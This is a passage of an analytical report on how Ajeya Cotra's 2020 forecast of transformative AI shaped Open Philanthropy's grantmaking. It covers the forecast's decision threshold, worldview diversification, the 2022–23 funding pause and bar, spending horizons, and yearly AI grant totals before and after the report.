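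Cotra disagreed, at least about her employer. She wrote that the difference between the two dates was a big deal and that "it would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". She said colleagues were working on internal projects that could convince them of much shorter timelines than hers. She accepted that many individuals might not change careers over an 18-year difference, but thought many others, particularly people early in their careers, should change their plans substantially.

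She did not say which priorities would change, by how much, or why staff were looking for evidence of earlier arrival in particular. They may have suspected that her median was too late, since several had started with higher probabilities for 2036, or thought that estimating too late would be a worse mistake than estimating too early.

Kokotajlo also asked Cotra what would have gone wrong with her forecast if transformative AI arrived in 2025. She guessed that the effective horizon length would have been about one token (a word or part of a word), that a model of about 10 trillion parameters would have been large enough, and that she would have been wrong to take so much comfort from how little revenue AI was earning. Researchers could investigate these claims without waiting for 2025, and a funder that wanted early warning of an error had reason to pay for the work.

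### The threshold of "tens of percent"

Cotra gave her fullest account of the forecast's purpose in May 2021, when Filan asked which decisions depended on it. She said the most important threshold for Open Philanthropy, and she thought for many others, was a compelling case for a "tens of percent" chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years.

If Open Philanthropy accepted such a case, it would put more resources into AI relative to other existential risks, and more into existential risks relative to its other causes. Its AI spending would also be "more opinionated", meaning that staff would make grants based on more specific assumptions. If AI is only 10 or 20 years away, there is a fair chance that a funder already knows which institutions will play a big part in building it, and even which model architectures they will use. The funder can then pay for research, advocacy and strategy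 that would be wasted if those guesses were wrong. This clearly departs from the preference Karnofsky stated in 2016 for grants that did not depend on precise predictions.

Cotra wanted an account of how transformative AI could be built by 2036, as well as a high probability that it would be. Someone who knows nothing about AI might say 15% out of ignorance, and would have no grounds for betting on a particular company or design. This helps explain how two years of research could be useful to Open Philanthropy even though the probability came out close to the figure it started with.

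Whether her forecast met the threshold is debatable. Astral Codex Ten gives its probability of arrival by 2031 as 10%. A straight line between Cotra's 15% for 2036 and 47% for 2050 gives about 24% for 2040. The probability therefore rises from about 10% to about 24% over the window from 10 to 20 years after 2020, and reaches 20% only near the end. Cotra treated the threshold as met. In the same answer she cited Karnofsky's minimum of 10%, so she was probably using "tens of percent" to mean about 10% or more.

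The details of her model matter more with a threshold of 20% than with one of 10%. She told Filan that the 2036 probability was the one "we look at". It rose from 20% to 25% when she let the largest training budget double every year, faster than she had assumed, and it was 12% without algorithmic progress. All of these figures are above 10%, so Open Philanthropy would have reached the same decision with any of these inputs if it had used the lower threshold. The 12% would have been too low for a 20% threshold, as would the 15% that she usually gave.

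Cotra did not give dollar amounts. Crossing the threshold meant spending more on AI, but how much more depended on other judgements, including how much good the last dollar spent would do.

### Persuading people outside and inside

Cotra called the question about the next 10 to 20 years both decision-relevant and "persuasion relevant". Open Philanthropy wanted other people to work on AI risk, and it could not persuade them with a hunch that the technology might come soon.

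She told 80,000 Hours that she had framed much of the report to convince sceptical academics that it was reasonable to think there was a substantial chance of extraordinary AI within a few decades. This drew her to hardware forecasting, where she could say "stuff that didn't sound stupid", even though the amount of computation such AI would require was by far the most important part of the forecast and the hardest to defend.

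By the time Cotra published, some of the people she had set out to convince were arguing that her dates were too late. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and the language model impressed many academics who had dismissed its predecessor. Cotra saw some write on Twitter that they had expected human-level AI to be at least 50 years away and now thought it was 10. She was a little sorry not to have published earlier, when she would have "had a lot of people arguing with me that it can never happen".

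The report could affect spending indirectly by persuading researchers who might then become grantees, easing the shortage of people to fund. Cotra did not expect the report to solve this shortage by itself. She thought early, limited failures of AI systems would probably do more, because they would draw everyone's attention to the problem.

The report gave staff at Open Philanthropy an argument they could examine, whereas before they had to trust Karnofsky's advisers. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky recalled that the reasoning behind the organisation's longtermist strategy had existed only in informal conversations, on whiteboards and in Google Docs. He called it "very unhealthy" to make such a large bet on that basis. Staff therefore began writing long technical reports, which they called worldview investigations, to set out the most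 important parts of the argument so that a sceptic could criticise them.

### Karnofsky's probabilities in 2021

In 2021 Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive, published a series of blog posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In one of them, Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He based these figures on several technical reports, many of which Open Philanthropy had produced to inform its longtermist grantmaking. He set Cotra's beside the others:

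| Source of the estimate | By 2036 | By mid-century or soon after | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| "Semi-informative priors" | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two-thirds |

The "semi-informative priors" report describes what an outsider should expect if they know nothing about how AI works, only how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how much they have invested and that they have not yet succeeded. Karnofsky also cited an extrapolation of long-run economic history that projected the world economy would be growing by more than 30% a year by some time between 2043 and 2065.

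His own median was about five years later than the one he attributed to Cotra's method, and his probability for 2100 was lower. He did not say what weight he gave each approach, so readers cannot tell how much her report changed his forecast. His figure for 2036 had barely changed since 2016, although five of the 20 years had passed. Since "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" are both minimums, his best guess could have risen or fallen considerably.

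Later that year, Karnofsky wrote in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it very useful. He treated the result as a loose limit on how late transformative AI was likely to arrive. Read this way, the forecast is an argument against ignoring AI for the next few decades, but it doesn't show that a funder can safely wait until 2050.

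Karnofsky described the research as an attempt to prove himself wrong. Several years earlier, he and some colleagues had come to suspect that this might be the most important century, and "before acting on it too much" they wanted to look for fatal flaws. They first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but could not state the case precisely enough for anyone to attack it. So they wrote the reports and commissioned outside reviews, including reviews of Cotra's report by machine learning researchers. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but Karnofsky thought none had shown a conflict with a clear expert consensus, and he came away believing the hypothesis more strongly. He also conceded that the people with the best counterarguments might find the idea too silly to engage with.

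In the podcast interview, Karnofsky said that the longtermist team had already been making "very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" on the basis of the hypothesis. This is consistent with his wish to test it before acting on it too much, since Open Philanthropy had far more money still to give. The reports therefore examined a commitment that staff had already made, as Cotra's remark about an interim bet also suggests.

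The hypothesis covers much more than when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky argued that humanity could eventually build a stable civilisation across the galaxy, that automated science could compress 100,000 years of progress into ten years or even one, and that AI could make this happen before 2100. Cotra's forecast supports only the claim about AI, and a median of 2080 would have supported it nearly as well as one of 2050. So his statement is good evidence that large sums depended on expecting transformative AI this century, but weak evidence that they depended on Cotra's median. Karnofsky did think the probability had to be substantial, and he was not sure that a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century would justify the same decisions.

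### Tracing the reasons to grants

All these remarks date from the years when Open Philanthropy was making the decisions, and they come from Cotra, who wrote the forecast, and Karnofsky, who was one of the people in charge. That makes them more reliable than recollections offered after the forecast had become controversial. But both had some reason to stress its importance, since Cotra was explaining two years of her own work and Karnofsky was promoting a series of essays that relied on it. Neither named a grant that Open Philanthropy had approved, enlarged or refused because of a probability in the forecast.

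Cotra did mention one funded project directly linked to the report. She told Filan that since she finished the report, Open Philanthropy had been working with a grantee who was collecting data on how quickly algorithms had improved. The rate of improvement was one of the weakest inputs to her model, so the data could improve a later forecast, but the project had little to do with whether the median was 2050 or 2032.

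Filan also asked whether the report had helped Cotra with the list of research projects she was drawing up in May 2021. Cotra said that writing the report had been very useful, because she had learned a lot about machine learning and met many people working on it. But she did not think its contents had been all that valuable for this purpose, and said her ideas did not trace back to a particular probability in a particular timeframe. She was speaking only about her own projects, which were at an early stage, and not about how her colleagues divided money between causes.

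## Budget rules: dividing money between causes and over time

Cotra and Karnofsky both said that large sums depended on when transformative AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy also had to decide how to divide the fortune between groups of causes and over how many years to spend it, and it published its reasoning on both questions. Beliefs about AI played some part in how it divided the money, but there is little sign that arrival dates determined how many years it would take to spend it.

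### Worldview diversification

A funder that wants to do the most good could measure every grant on one scale, such as lives improved per dollar, and fund whichever cause scores highest. In a 2018 update on how it chose causes, Open Philanthropy explained why it was moving away from this approach. In one of its examples, a dollar spent campaigning against cages improves 1,000 years of chicken life, while a good global health charity needs $500 to improve one year of human life. A funder who thinks there is a 50% chance that chickens matter 1% as much as people, and otherwise don't matter at all, might count a chicken as 0.5% of a person. By that count, the campaign does 2,500 times as much good per dollar, so the health charity gets nothing.

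The answer also depends on the unit. If the funder measures value in chicken lives instead, and allows a small chance that one human life is worth an astronomical number of them, all the money goes to helping people. Open Philanthropy knew of no clear principle for choosing between the two calculations. It had the same difficulty comparing people alive today with the far larger number who might live later if humanity avoids extinction.

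Open Philanthropy's solution was worldview diversification, an idea from Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016). A worldview here is a set of highly debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The funder divides its money into "buckets", one for each worldview it finds plausible, and spends each bucket by that worldview's standards. It had three main buckets in mind. The longtermist bucket would fund work to improve the distant future, mostly by preventing global catastrophes. The other two would fund work that does good within the next few decades, one counting only benefits to people and the other counting benefits to animals as well.

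There were also practical reasons to divide money between causes. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter version for general readers, pointed out that ten times as much money for one cause might do only twice as much good. Staff who knew several causes could also change direction as they learned more.

Open Philanthropy expected to recommend that at least half of its available money go to the longtermist bucket. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. It also planned to spend at least $50 million a year on policy and another $50 million a year on scientific research for at least five years, partly to build expertise and attract good staff. Farm animal welfare would keep at least its existing budget. The rest was undecided, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

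### How far a forecast could change the shares

Suppose the fortune is $10 billion and the longtermist bucket gets half. Staff then conclude from a new forecast that AI grants do ten times as much good as they had thought. If Open Philanthropy compared everything on one scale, it might move most of the $10 billion to AI. With separate buckets, it can move money to AI from biosecurity and other longtermist work, but the $5 billion for people and animals alive today stays where it is.

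This limit was flexible, because 50% was a minimum and the update described a way to raise it. Staff could imagine each worldview as a person who makes a deal with the others, which Open Philanthropy called a "fairness agreement", before anyone knows how dangerous the coming century will be. The longtermist might get extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years proved to be above some level, and give money up if it was below another. Open Philanthropy added that if its views on transformative AI were correct, the present was an unusually good time to influence the distant future, which favoured a large longtermist share.

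A forecast could therefore affect the division of money, but an agreement of this kind depends on the risk over a whole century. Most of the probability falls within that century whether the median is 2040 or 2060, so moving from one to the other would barely change the longtermist share. The 2020 report cannot explain the original 50% either, because Open Philanthropy published that figure more than two years earlier.

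Any change would also have reached grantees slowly, because Open Philanthropy preferred stable budgets that let specialists plan and intended to spread large changes over several years. It thought its giving might not peak for a decade or more. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, it said it still had work to do on choosing causes and on worldview diversification before it tried to raise annual giving much further.

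Worldview diversification does not limit the pace of spending in this way. Under the 2018 plan, staff would compare the value of a longtermist grant with that of the last longtermist dollar they expected to spend, rather than the last dollar of the whole fortune, as before. A forecast that transformative AI would arrive early could still have persuaded them to spend the longtermist budget faster.

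### The pause of November 2022

The clearest evidence about spending pace comes from the FTX crisis. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been funding work on AI and pandemics through the FTX Future Fund, which supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. On 11 November 2022, Beckstead and colleagues announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants.

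That month Karnofsky paused most of Open Philanthropy's new longtermist commitments, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Staff could still make urgent grants, especially small ones, that were very likely to clear any new funding bar. He expected the pause to last about a month.

He gave several reasons for raising the bar. Without FTX, more good projects would be competing for Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy also had less to give because markets had fallen, particularly shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's own spending had both been growing, and he expected that to continue. He did not mention when transformative AI might arrive.

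### How staff set the new bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how staff had worked out the new bar:

1. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They used rough estimates of impact and their own intuitions. Karnofsky merged the lists, and the exercise also included some grants by FTX-associated funders.
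2. Staff assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30–50% of all the money available to Open Philanthropy.
3. They estimated how much yearly spending would use up that money in 20 to 50 years.
4. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. With "a heavy dose of intuition", they agreed to fund tier 4 and better. They would also fund tier 5 under some conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

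About 40% of the longtermist money granted in the previous 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate of the share that would have cleared the new bar. Haydn Belfield, a reader, counted 142 longtermist grants from that period in the public grants database, worth about $235 million, so between $94 million and $165 million would have cleared the bar. One $38.9 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, made up a sixth of the total, so the percentages depended heavily on how staff ranked a few large grants.

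Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to stay level or rise despite the higher bar, because so many more good projects now lacked another funder.

Longtermist grants had received 30% of all funding through 2022, the bottom of the 30–50% range. The top, 50%, was the minimum share that Open Philanthropy had foreseen for them in 2018. Longtermist causes were therefore still well short of their intended share, though Open Philanthropy meant the 2018 figure to apply to the whole fortune, not to each year's giving. Up to then, something other than the division into buckets had kept AI spending down.

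Karnofsky also explained why he had not used the last-dollar rule, which he still thought ideal in theory. He had tried to apply it and seen others try, but he never found the results convincing enough to depart from more informal methods. When a reader asked whether the bar for impact had doubled or tripled, he had no good answer.

An arrival forecast like the 2020 report's would naturally enter the calculation through a last-dollar estimate, but Karnofsky instead used a method that needs only the size of the fund, the longtermist share and a number of years. Beliefs about timing could still have affected how staff ranked individual grants, although he doubted that differing opinions about future opportunities had changed the order much. Readers could not check this because Karnofsky's post contains only the percentages, although several asked to see the tiers and some grantees offered to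 let Open Philanthropy publish theirs.

### What 20 to 50 years means in dollars

If Open Philanthropy had, for example, $10 billion in total, longtermist work would get $3 billion to $5 billion. If the money earned nothing, $3 billion spread over 50 years would be $60 million a year, and $5 billion spread over 20 years would be $250 million a year.

Karnofsky's figures assume that investments return 5% a year after inflation. At that rate, a fund can spend about 8% of its starting value every year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. The table compares plans that begin in 2023 and spend the same amount each year.

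| | 20-year plan | 50-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending, no returns | $150–250 million | $60–100 million |
| Yearly spending, 5% returns | $240–400 million | $165–275 million |
| Share of starting sum left in 2036, no returns | 35% | 74% |
| Share of starting sum left in 2036, 5% returns | 46% | 92% |
| Share of starting sum left in 2050, no returns | 0% | 46% |
| Share of starting sum left in 2050, 5% returns | 0% | 74% |

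Karnofsky thought the choice between 20 and 50 years made no huge difference to a year's budget, and with returns included, the shorter plan spends only about 45% more per year. But the two plans leave very different amounts for later. On Cotra's median of about 2050, a funder following the 50-year plan has an even chance of still having at least 46% of its money when transformative AI arrives, or 74% if the money earns 5%.

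The actual rate under the new bar was lower than in either plan. Karnofsky wrote that spending would have to roughly double to use up the money in about 20 years. If 8% is the 20-year rate, Open Philanthropy was planning to spend about 4% of its longtermist money a year, or $120–200 million in the example. That is less than the 5% the money was expected to earn, so the fund would keep growing until spending rose. It is also below the 5% minimum that Cook and Corlouer had recommended three months earlier.

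### Timelines and the choice of horizon

Plans of 20 and 50 years starting in 2023 end in 2043 and 2073, on either side of Cotra's 2050 median. This may be a coincidence, since Karnofsky did not mention AI timelines in the post. He assumed that the number of good grants would grow faster than the available money for a few years and then at about the same rate. In the long run, he wanted to be on pace to spend everything within about 20 years, and he hoped that other funders would have come in by then.

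Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, a reader, asked how he had chosen the numbers. Cirstea wrote that many forecasters now expected AI much sooner and that even Cotra had discussed her own shorter timelines. He asked whether Open Philanthropy should consider spending at least its AI money over five to ten years. With 5% returns, a ten-year plan would spend about 13% of the starting sum each year, and a five-year plan about 23%. Another reader, Robi Rahman, thought it made no sense to fund safety research slowly for 50 years if artificial general intelligence was 20 years away.

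Karnofsky replied seven weeks after the post. He wrote that even a median timeline "well under 20 years" would not obviously justify spending everything in less than 20. Open Philanthropy might want extra money for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to fund. He also considered a 10–25% chance that AI would take longer to be some reason to keep money back. He would have considered spending faster if enough strong grants were available at a lower bar, but after looking over the ranked list he did not think there were enough.

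This is the best evidence of what the horizon depended on. Karnofsky defended the horizon to a critic who expected AI well before 2043, so he did not need Cotra's 2050 median to justify it. But he did so after the decision, and an earlier belief that AI was probably decades away may have made 20 to 50 years seem a natural range.

### The case for holding money back

The chance of a late arrival justifies less saving than Karnofsky's horizon implies. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI will not arrive within ten years, money earns 5% a year, and each decade's results are proportional to its spending raised to the power 0.3, the figure Cook and Corlouer used for research. The best plan then reserves about 15% of today's money for the second decade, or about 4% if the chance is 10%. By comparison, a 20-year plan with level spending reserves about 38%.

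Most of the case must therefore rest on money being more useful during crunch time. Tristan Cook agreed with Karnofsky in the comments and said that some of his own models included a similar period, when the funder spends much of its remaining money after a clear warning sign. Another reader quoted Karnofsky's advice to individual donors. Karnofsky expected that it would become clearer which actions would help, and that safety research would become more expensive as it required larger AI models. Both are reasons to keep money for later, though he was not writing about Open Philanthropy's budget.

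Some models favour slow spending without a special crunch time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends spending about 3% a year once AI's median arrival date is within a few decades, and investing everything if arrival this decade is very unlikely. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5%, even if AI arrives early. Both are far below the 35% that Cook and Corlouer's model reaches in some cases. One reason is that in the models that favour slow spending, money keeps some value after AI arrives, which would not matter to a funder that cares only about AI safety.

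In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill made a much stronger case for waiting. He estimated that a large donor might give away only 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029 and save the rest for an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress. By then donors' fortunes would have grown, and they could spend them on AI systems that do the work of human researchers. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), Carol N argued for giving away 30–50% by the same date. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so the total available for charity may grow as fast as any one donor's investments, and a dollar is a bigger part of the total today. She also warned that people might have little influence left by the time the money was ready.

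Her most important point for Karnofsky's crunch time is that organisations take years to work out what to do, hire staff and earn trust, however much money they are offered. A funder that saves for a crunch time also has to spend enough beforehand to create organisations that can use the savings.

### Share prices, FTX and beliefs about AI

Shorter AI timelines should lower a funder's bar for making grants, but Open Philanthropy raised its bar in 2023, so other factors outweighed any such effect.

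According to Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, published in 2024, its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because of a drop in Meta's share price. They then regained half of the loss, which left them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

A loss of that size affects a yearly budget more than the choice between a 20-year and a 50-year plan does. If a fund halves and still earns 5% a year, keeping yearly spending the same would shorten a 50-year plan to about 12 years and a 20-year plan to less than eight.

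Open Philanthropy also roughly doubled its bar for global health grants, and gave the fall in its assets as a reason. Those grants do not depend on when AI arrives, and FTX had mainly funded other causes. Falling share prices could therefore raise a bar substantially without any change in beliefs about AI.

FTX's collapse cost Open Philanthropy no money, but it changed which grants were worth making. Alexander Berger, who became Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive in 2023, gave the example of Wytham Abbey, a building near Oxford that the organisation had helped to buy as a conference venue. When staff considered the grant, the bar was lower because FTX was promising huge sums and money seemed plentiful. After the collapse the bar rose, the abbey no longer met it, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell. Berger did not think this alone made the grant a mistake. He wrote that if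 a funder's expected money halves and none of its past grants now look weak, it had been too cautious before.

These changes should push the bar and the longtermist share in different directions:

| Change | Effect on the longtermist bar | Effect on the longtermist share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's shares fall | Higher | None directly |
| FTX stops funding | Higher | Larger, because better projects lack money |
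| More good projects apply | Higher | Larger |
| Staff expect AI sooner | Lower | Larger |

An increase in the longtermist share is weak evidence of shorter timelines, because FTX's collapse and a growing field would also have raised that share. A lower funding bar would be better evidence.

### The planned doubling

At the end of 2022, staff also began to reconsider how Moskovitz and Tuna should divide their money between the global health and wellbeing portfolio and the global catastrophic risks portfolio, formerly called longtermist. They decided to keep the higher bar for catastrophic risks and to aim to roughly double spending on them over the next few years, but only if they found enough grants that met that bar. Open Philanthropy also cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, its 2020 level.

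Staff thought the doubling might be possible because the supply of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year. At that rate, the supply would double in less than two years, though growth showed early signs of slowing. In 2023, spending on catastrophic risks hardly rose, and Open Philanthropy concentrated on hiring people who could make more grants later.

The planned increase is close to the one Karnofsky allowed for in January 2023. If the fund stayed the same size, doubling would raise annual spending from about 4% of the longtermist money to about 8%, the rate that would exhaust the money in 20 years. Open Philanthropy could therefore double its spending without adopting a horizon shorter than 20 years.

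Beliefs about AI probably contributed to the decision. Berger mentioned the surge of public interest in AI alongside the fall in assets and the loss of FTX, and he thought it now seemed clearer that AI was likely to transform society within a few decades. In early 2023 Moskovitz had named shorter timelines and FTX's disappearance as reasons to spend more on existential risk. Neither man said how much of the increase was due to AI.

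### Spending down within a lifetime

Moskovitz and Tuna also aim to give away their fortune within their lifetimes (known as spending down), which sets a separate deadline. Moskovitz was born in 1984, so a 50-year plan begun in 2023 would end when he was about 89. That would explain the upper end of Karnofsky's range without any forecast about AI, although Karnofsky did not give this reason in his January post.

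The couple's time also limited what staff could fund. In a 2024 statement, Good Ventures wrote that it had expanded quickly while working towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, and that the number of causes had stretched its leaders too thin. It dropped several small areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and, by default, stopped entering new causes. It still planned to increase its giving in most existing areas. Good Ventures made these decisions without Open Philanthropy's staff and acknowledged that it was probably passing up valuable grants.

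By March 2025, Good Ventures was approaching the yearly spending level that fitted its founders' aim. More than four years after Cotra's report, Open Philanthropy was still deciding whether to advise the foundation to spend significantly faster because transformative AI seemed closer. Berger (2025) called this a "central (and open) question" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. The answer would depend partly on whether staff could find good projects that could absorb the money quickly.

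A year later, Good Ventures was eager to speed up its giving, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026, but an extra dollar for one worldview could still mean a dollar less for another.

One of the largest increases was in global health. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, as GiveWell announced in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge and explained that it expected much more philanthropic money for such work in future. This follows the last-dollar rule, since saving a dollar is worth less if money will be plentiful later. Berger wrote in his letter that he expected the AI boom to produce a wave of new giving, so the boom may have accelerated grants for global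 health by making future donors richer.

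## Annual AI grant totals before and after the report

Open Philanthropy gave considerably more to AI in 2021 and 2022 than in an average year before Cotra released her forecast in September 2020. It then gave less in 2023. A few very large grants account for much of the change, and the totals also depend on what counts as an AI grant.

### Totals from 2015 to 2023

Open Philanthropy's grants database lists the recipient, focus area, amount and date of each grant, and labels most AI grants "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, a short statistical analysis from 2022, covers 107 grants with that label and fits a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line's slope and its projections for later years imply that those totals averaged about $31 million a year in 2020 dollars, or $216 million over the seven years.

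Three grants make up more than half of the $216 million: $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 and $38.9 million to CSET in 2021. Open Philanthropy also promised $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2021. That leaves about $81 million for all other AI grants over the seven years, so 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2020 cannot have averaged much more than $20 million a year.

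In early 2023, the database listed 47 grants labeled AI for 2022, worth $72 million in total. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the 2023 total at about $46 million.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's AI grants ($ million) | Straight-line trend ($ million, 2020 prices) | Estimates for the whole field ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20 or less on average | 3 | 3.3 |
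| 2016 | 20 or less on average | 12 | 6.6 |
| 2017 | at least 30 | 22 | 9 to 10.5 |
| 2018 | 20 or less on average | 31 | |
| 2019 | at least 55 | 40 | about 40 |
| 2020 | 20 or less on average | 50 | 10 to 50 |
| 2021 | at least 50 | 59 | |
| 2022 | 72 | 68 | |
| 2023 | 46 | 78 | about 80 from three main funds |

The trend figures for 2022 and 2023 extend the line beyond the years it was fitted to.

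The $216 million, $72 million and $46 million add up to $334 million, close to McAleese's count of about $336 million in AI safety grants since Open Philanthropy's founding. All of these figures come from the same database, so the match is a check on the arithmetic, not on whether the database is missing grants.

The estimates for the whole field are harder to compare. The figures for 2015 and 2016 and the higher one for 2017 come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Its forecast of $10.5 million for 2017 must leave out most of that year's OpenAI grant. Similarly, 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, which is less than CSET alone was promised. The wide range for 2020 comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The 2023 total is the sum of McAleese's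 figures for Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4.3 million), and excludes universities and AI companies.

### AI's share of all giving

By McAleese's count, AI safety received about 12% of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had given away, but the share varied a lot from year to year. 80,000 Hours put Open Philanthropy's total giving in 2019 at about $260 million, so the CSET grant alone was 21% of that year's giving. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million, about 6% of it to AI. Its total giving had nearly doubled over the previous two years, which suggests that it gave roughly $400 million in 2021 and that at least 12% of that went to AI.

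On these figures, AI's share of Open Philanthropy's grants was lower in 2023 than in 2019 or 2021. It should have risen after 2020 if the forecast had led Open Philanthropy to move money from other causes to AI. The 2019 share is unusually high because the database records five years of CSET's funding in January 2019, but the 2023 share is also only half the long-run average. Funding for global health and other causes grew faster than AI funding during those years, even though the AI total was higher than it had usually been before the report.

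### Why published totals disagree

The totals depend most on which grant labels are counted. In 2022 Open Philanthropy filed another $72 million under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", which paid for things like student groups, fellowships, office space and 80,000 Hours' marketing. Many of the people it supported went on to work on AI risk. Counting both labels gives about $145 million for 2022, twice the total for the AI label alone. The combined figure includes some grants that had little to do with AI, such as those for translations and debate camps, but the AI label alone leaves out much of the field building that Karnofsky had made a goal in 2016.

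Labels can also differ between copies of the same data. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* found only three grants with the AI label in Open Philanthropy's downloadable file, compared with 107 on its website. Good Ventures keeps a separate database in which one grant can have several topics. A 2019 grant to the Future of Life Institute, for example, appears under both global catastrophic risks and AI, so adding the topic totals together would count it twice.

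How grants are dated affects annual totals most when the grants are large. The Berkeley centre's $11 million covers five years, but the database assigns all of it to 2021. Spreading it evenly would put about $2 million in each year. The $55 million for CSET would become $11 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and the $30 million for OpenAI would become $10 million a year from 2017 to 2019. Totals based on approvals better reflect what staff had decided by a given date, while totals based on payments are closer to what researchers had available to spend.

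Some funders also give to other funders. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, and McAleese subtracted such grants from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice. This is correct for a field-wide total, but it understates Open Philanthropy's own contribution.

All of these problems affect the 2024 total. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives a 2024 total of $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field building. Tallies based on the public database are far lower. The $168 million counts commitments, so it includes later years of multi-year grants, and it also covers field building, much of which has a different label in the database. The description does not mention AI policy grants, so total AI spending may have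 been higher still.

Berger wrote in the review of 2024 that donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year, and that the database also generally left out their grants. He called the database an "increasingly inaccurate" picture of the organisation's work.

Other grants are missing because Open Philanthropy publishes them late or never. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of several funders' databases, originally concluded that funding linked to effective altruism had fallen steadily since 2022. One reader calculated from it that longtermist grants were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The overall decline disappeared after the compiler replaced the 2024 and 2025 figures with ones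 that allowed for unpublished grants and included other donors. The compiler warned that the new figures were not comparable with those for earlier years.

A rough calculation shows how $168 million could shrink to a much smaller public total. Suppose half of it was for field building, as in 2022, when the AI and field-building labels had equal amounts. That leaves $84 million with the AI label. If other donors supplied 15% of this, the Good Ventures part is $71 million. If a third of those grants were unpublished at the time of the count, the visible total is $48 million. The real proportions are uncertain, and 15% may be too high for AI, since many of the outside donors gave to a large new fund against lead poisoning. But assumptions like these are not unusual, and they would leave less than a third of the money visible to an outsider.

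Comparing the database's $46 million for 2023 with Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 makes spending appear to have nearly quadrupled in one year. Some of that increase is real, but some comes from switching definitions. Judging the report's influence requires a consistent definition, so the comparison below stops at 2023 and uses only grants with the AI label.

### Before and after September 2020

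Open Philanthropy committed at least $50 million to AI in 2021, so at most $166 million of the seven-year total belongs to the six years from 2015 to 2020. That allows a comparison of yearly averages, with and without the three grants of $30 million or more:

| | 2015–2020, per year | 2021–2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All grants with the AI label | at most $28 million | at least $56 million |
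| Without the three largest | at most $14 million | at least $43 million |

Average yearly giving at least doubled after the report, and at least tripled excluding the three largest grants. The rise is clearer without those grants because two of them came before the report. Inflation accounts for only a little of the rise.

The early average is low partly because Open Philanthropy was just beginning to fund AI in 2015 and 2016. But even from 2017 to 2020, it averaged no more than about $20 million a year without the OpenAI and CSET grants. In 2022, it committed $34 million without that year's three largest items, each over $10 million. The increase therefore came partly from a larger number of medium-sized grants, not just from a few exceptional ones.

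Some of the growth came before the forecast. Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant more than three years before Cotra's public release, and the first CSET grant ten months before her internal draft of November 2019. That CSET grant alone was larger than the 2023 total for all AI grants. These early grants are consistent with staff already acting on Karnofsky's 2016 probability, and they rule out Cotra's report as the reason Open Philanthropy began making large AI grants.

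ChatGPT came too late to explain the increase. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and only about $1.3 million of that year's $72 million in AI grants is dated December. In 2023, when ChatGPT made AI a major public issue, the total fell by more than a third. By then Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar.

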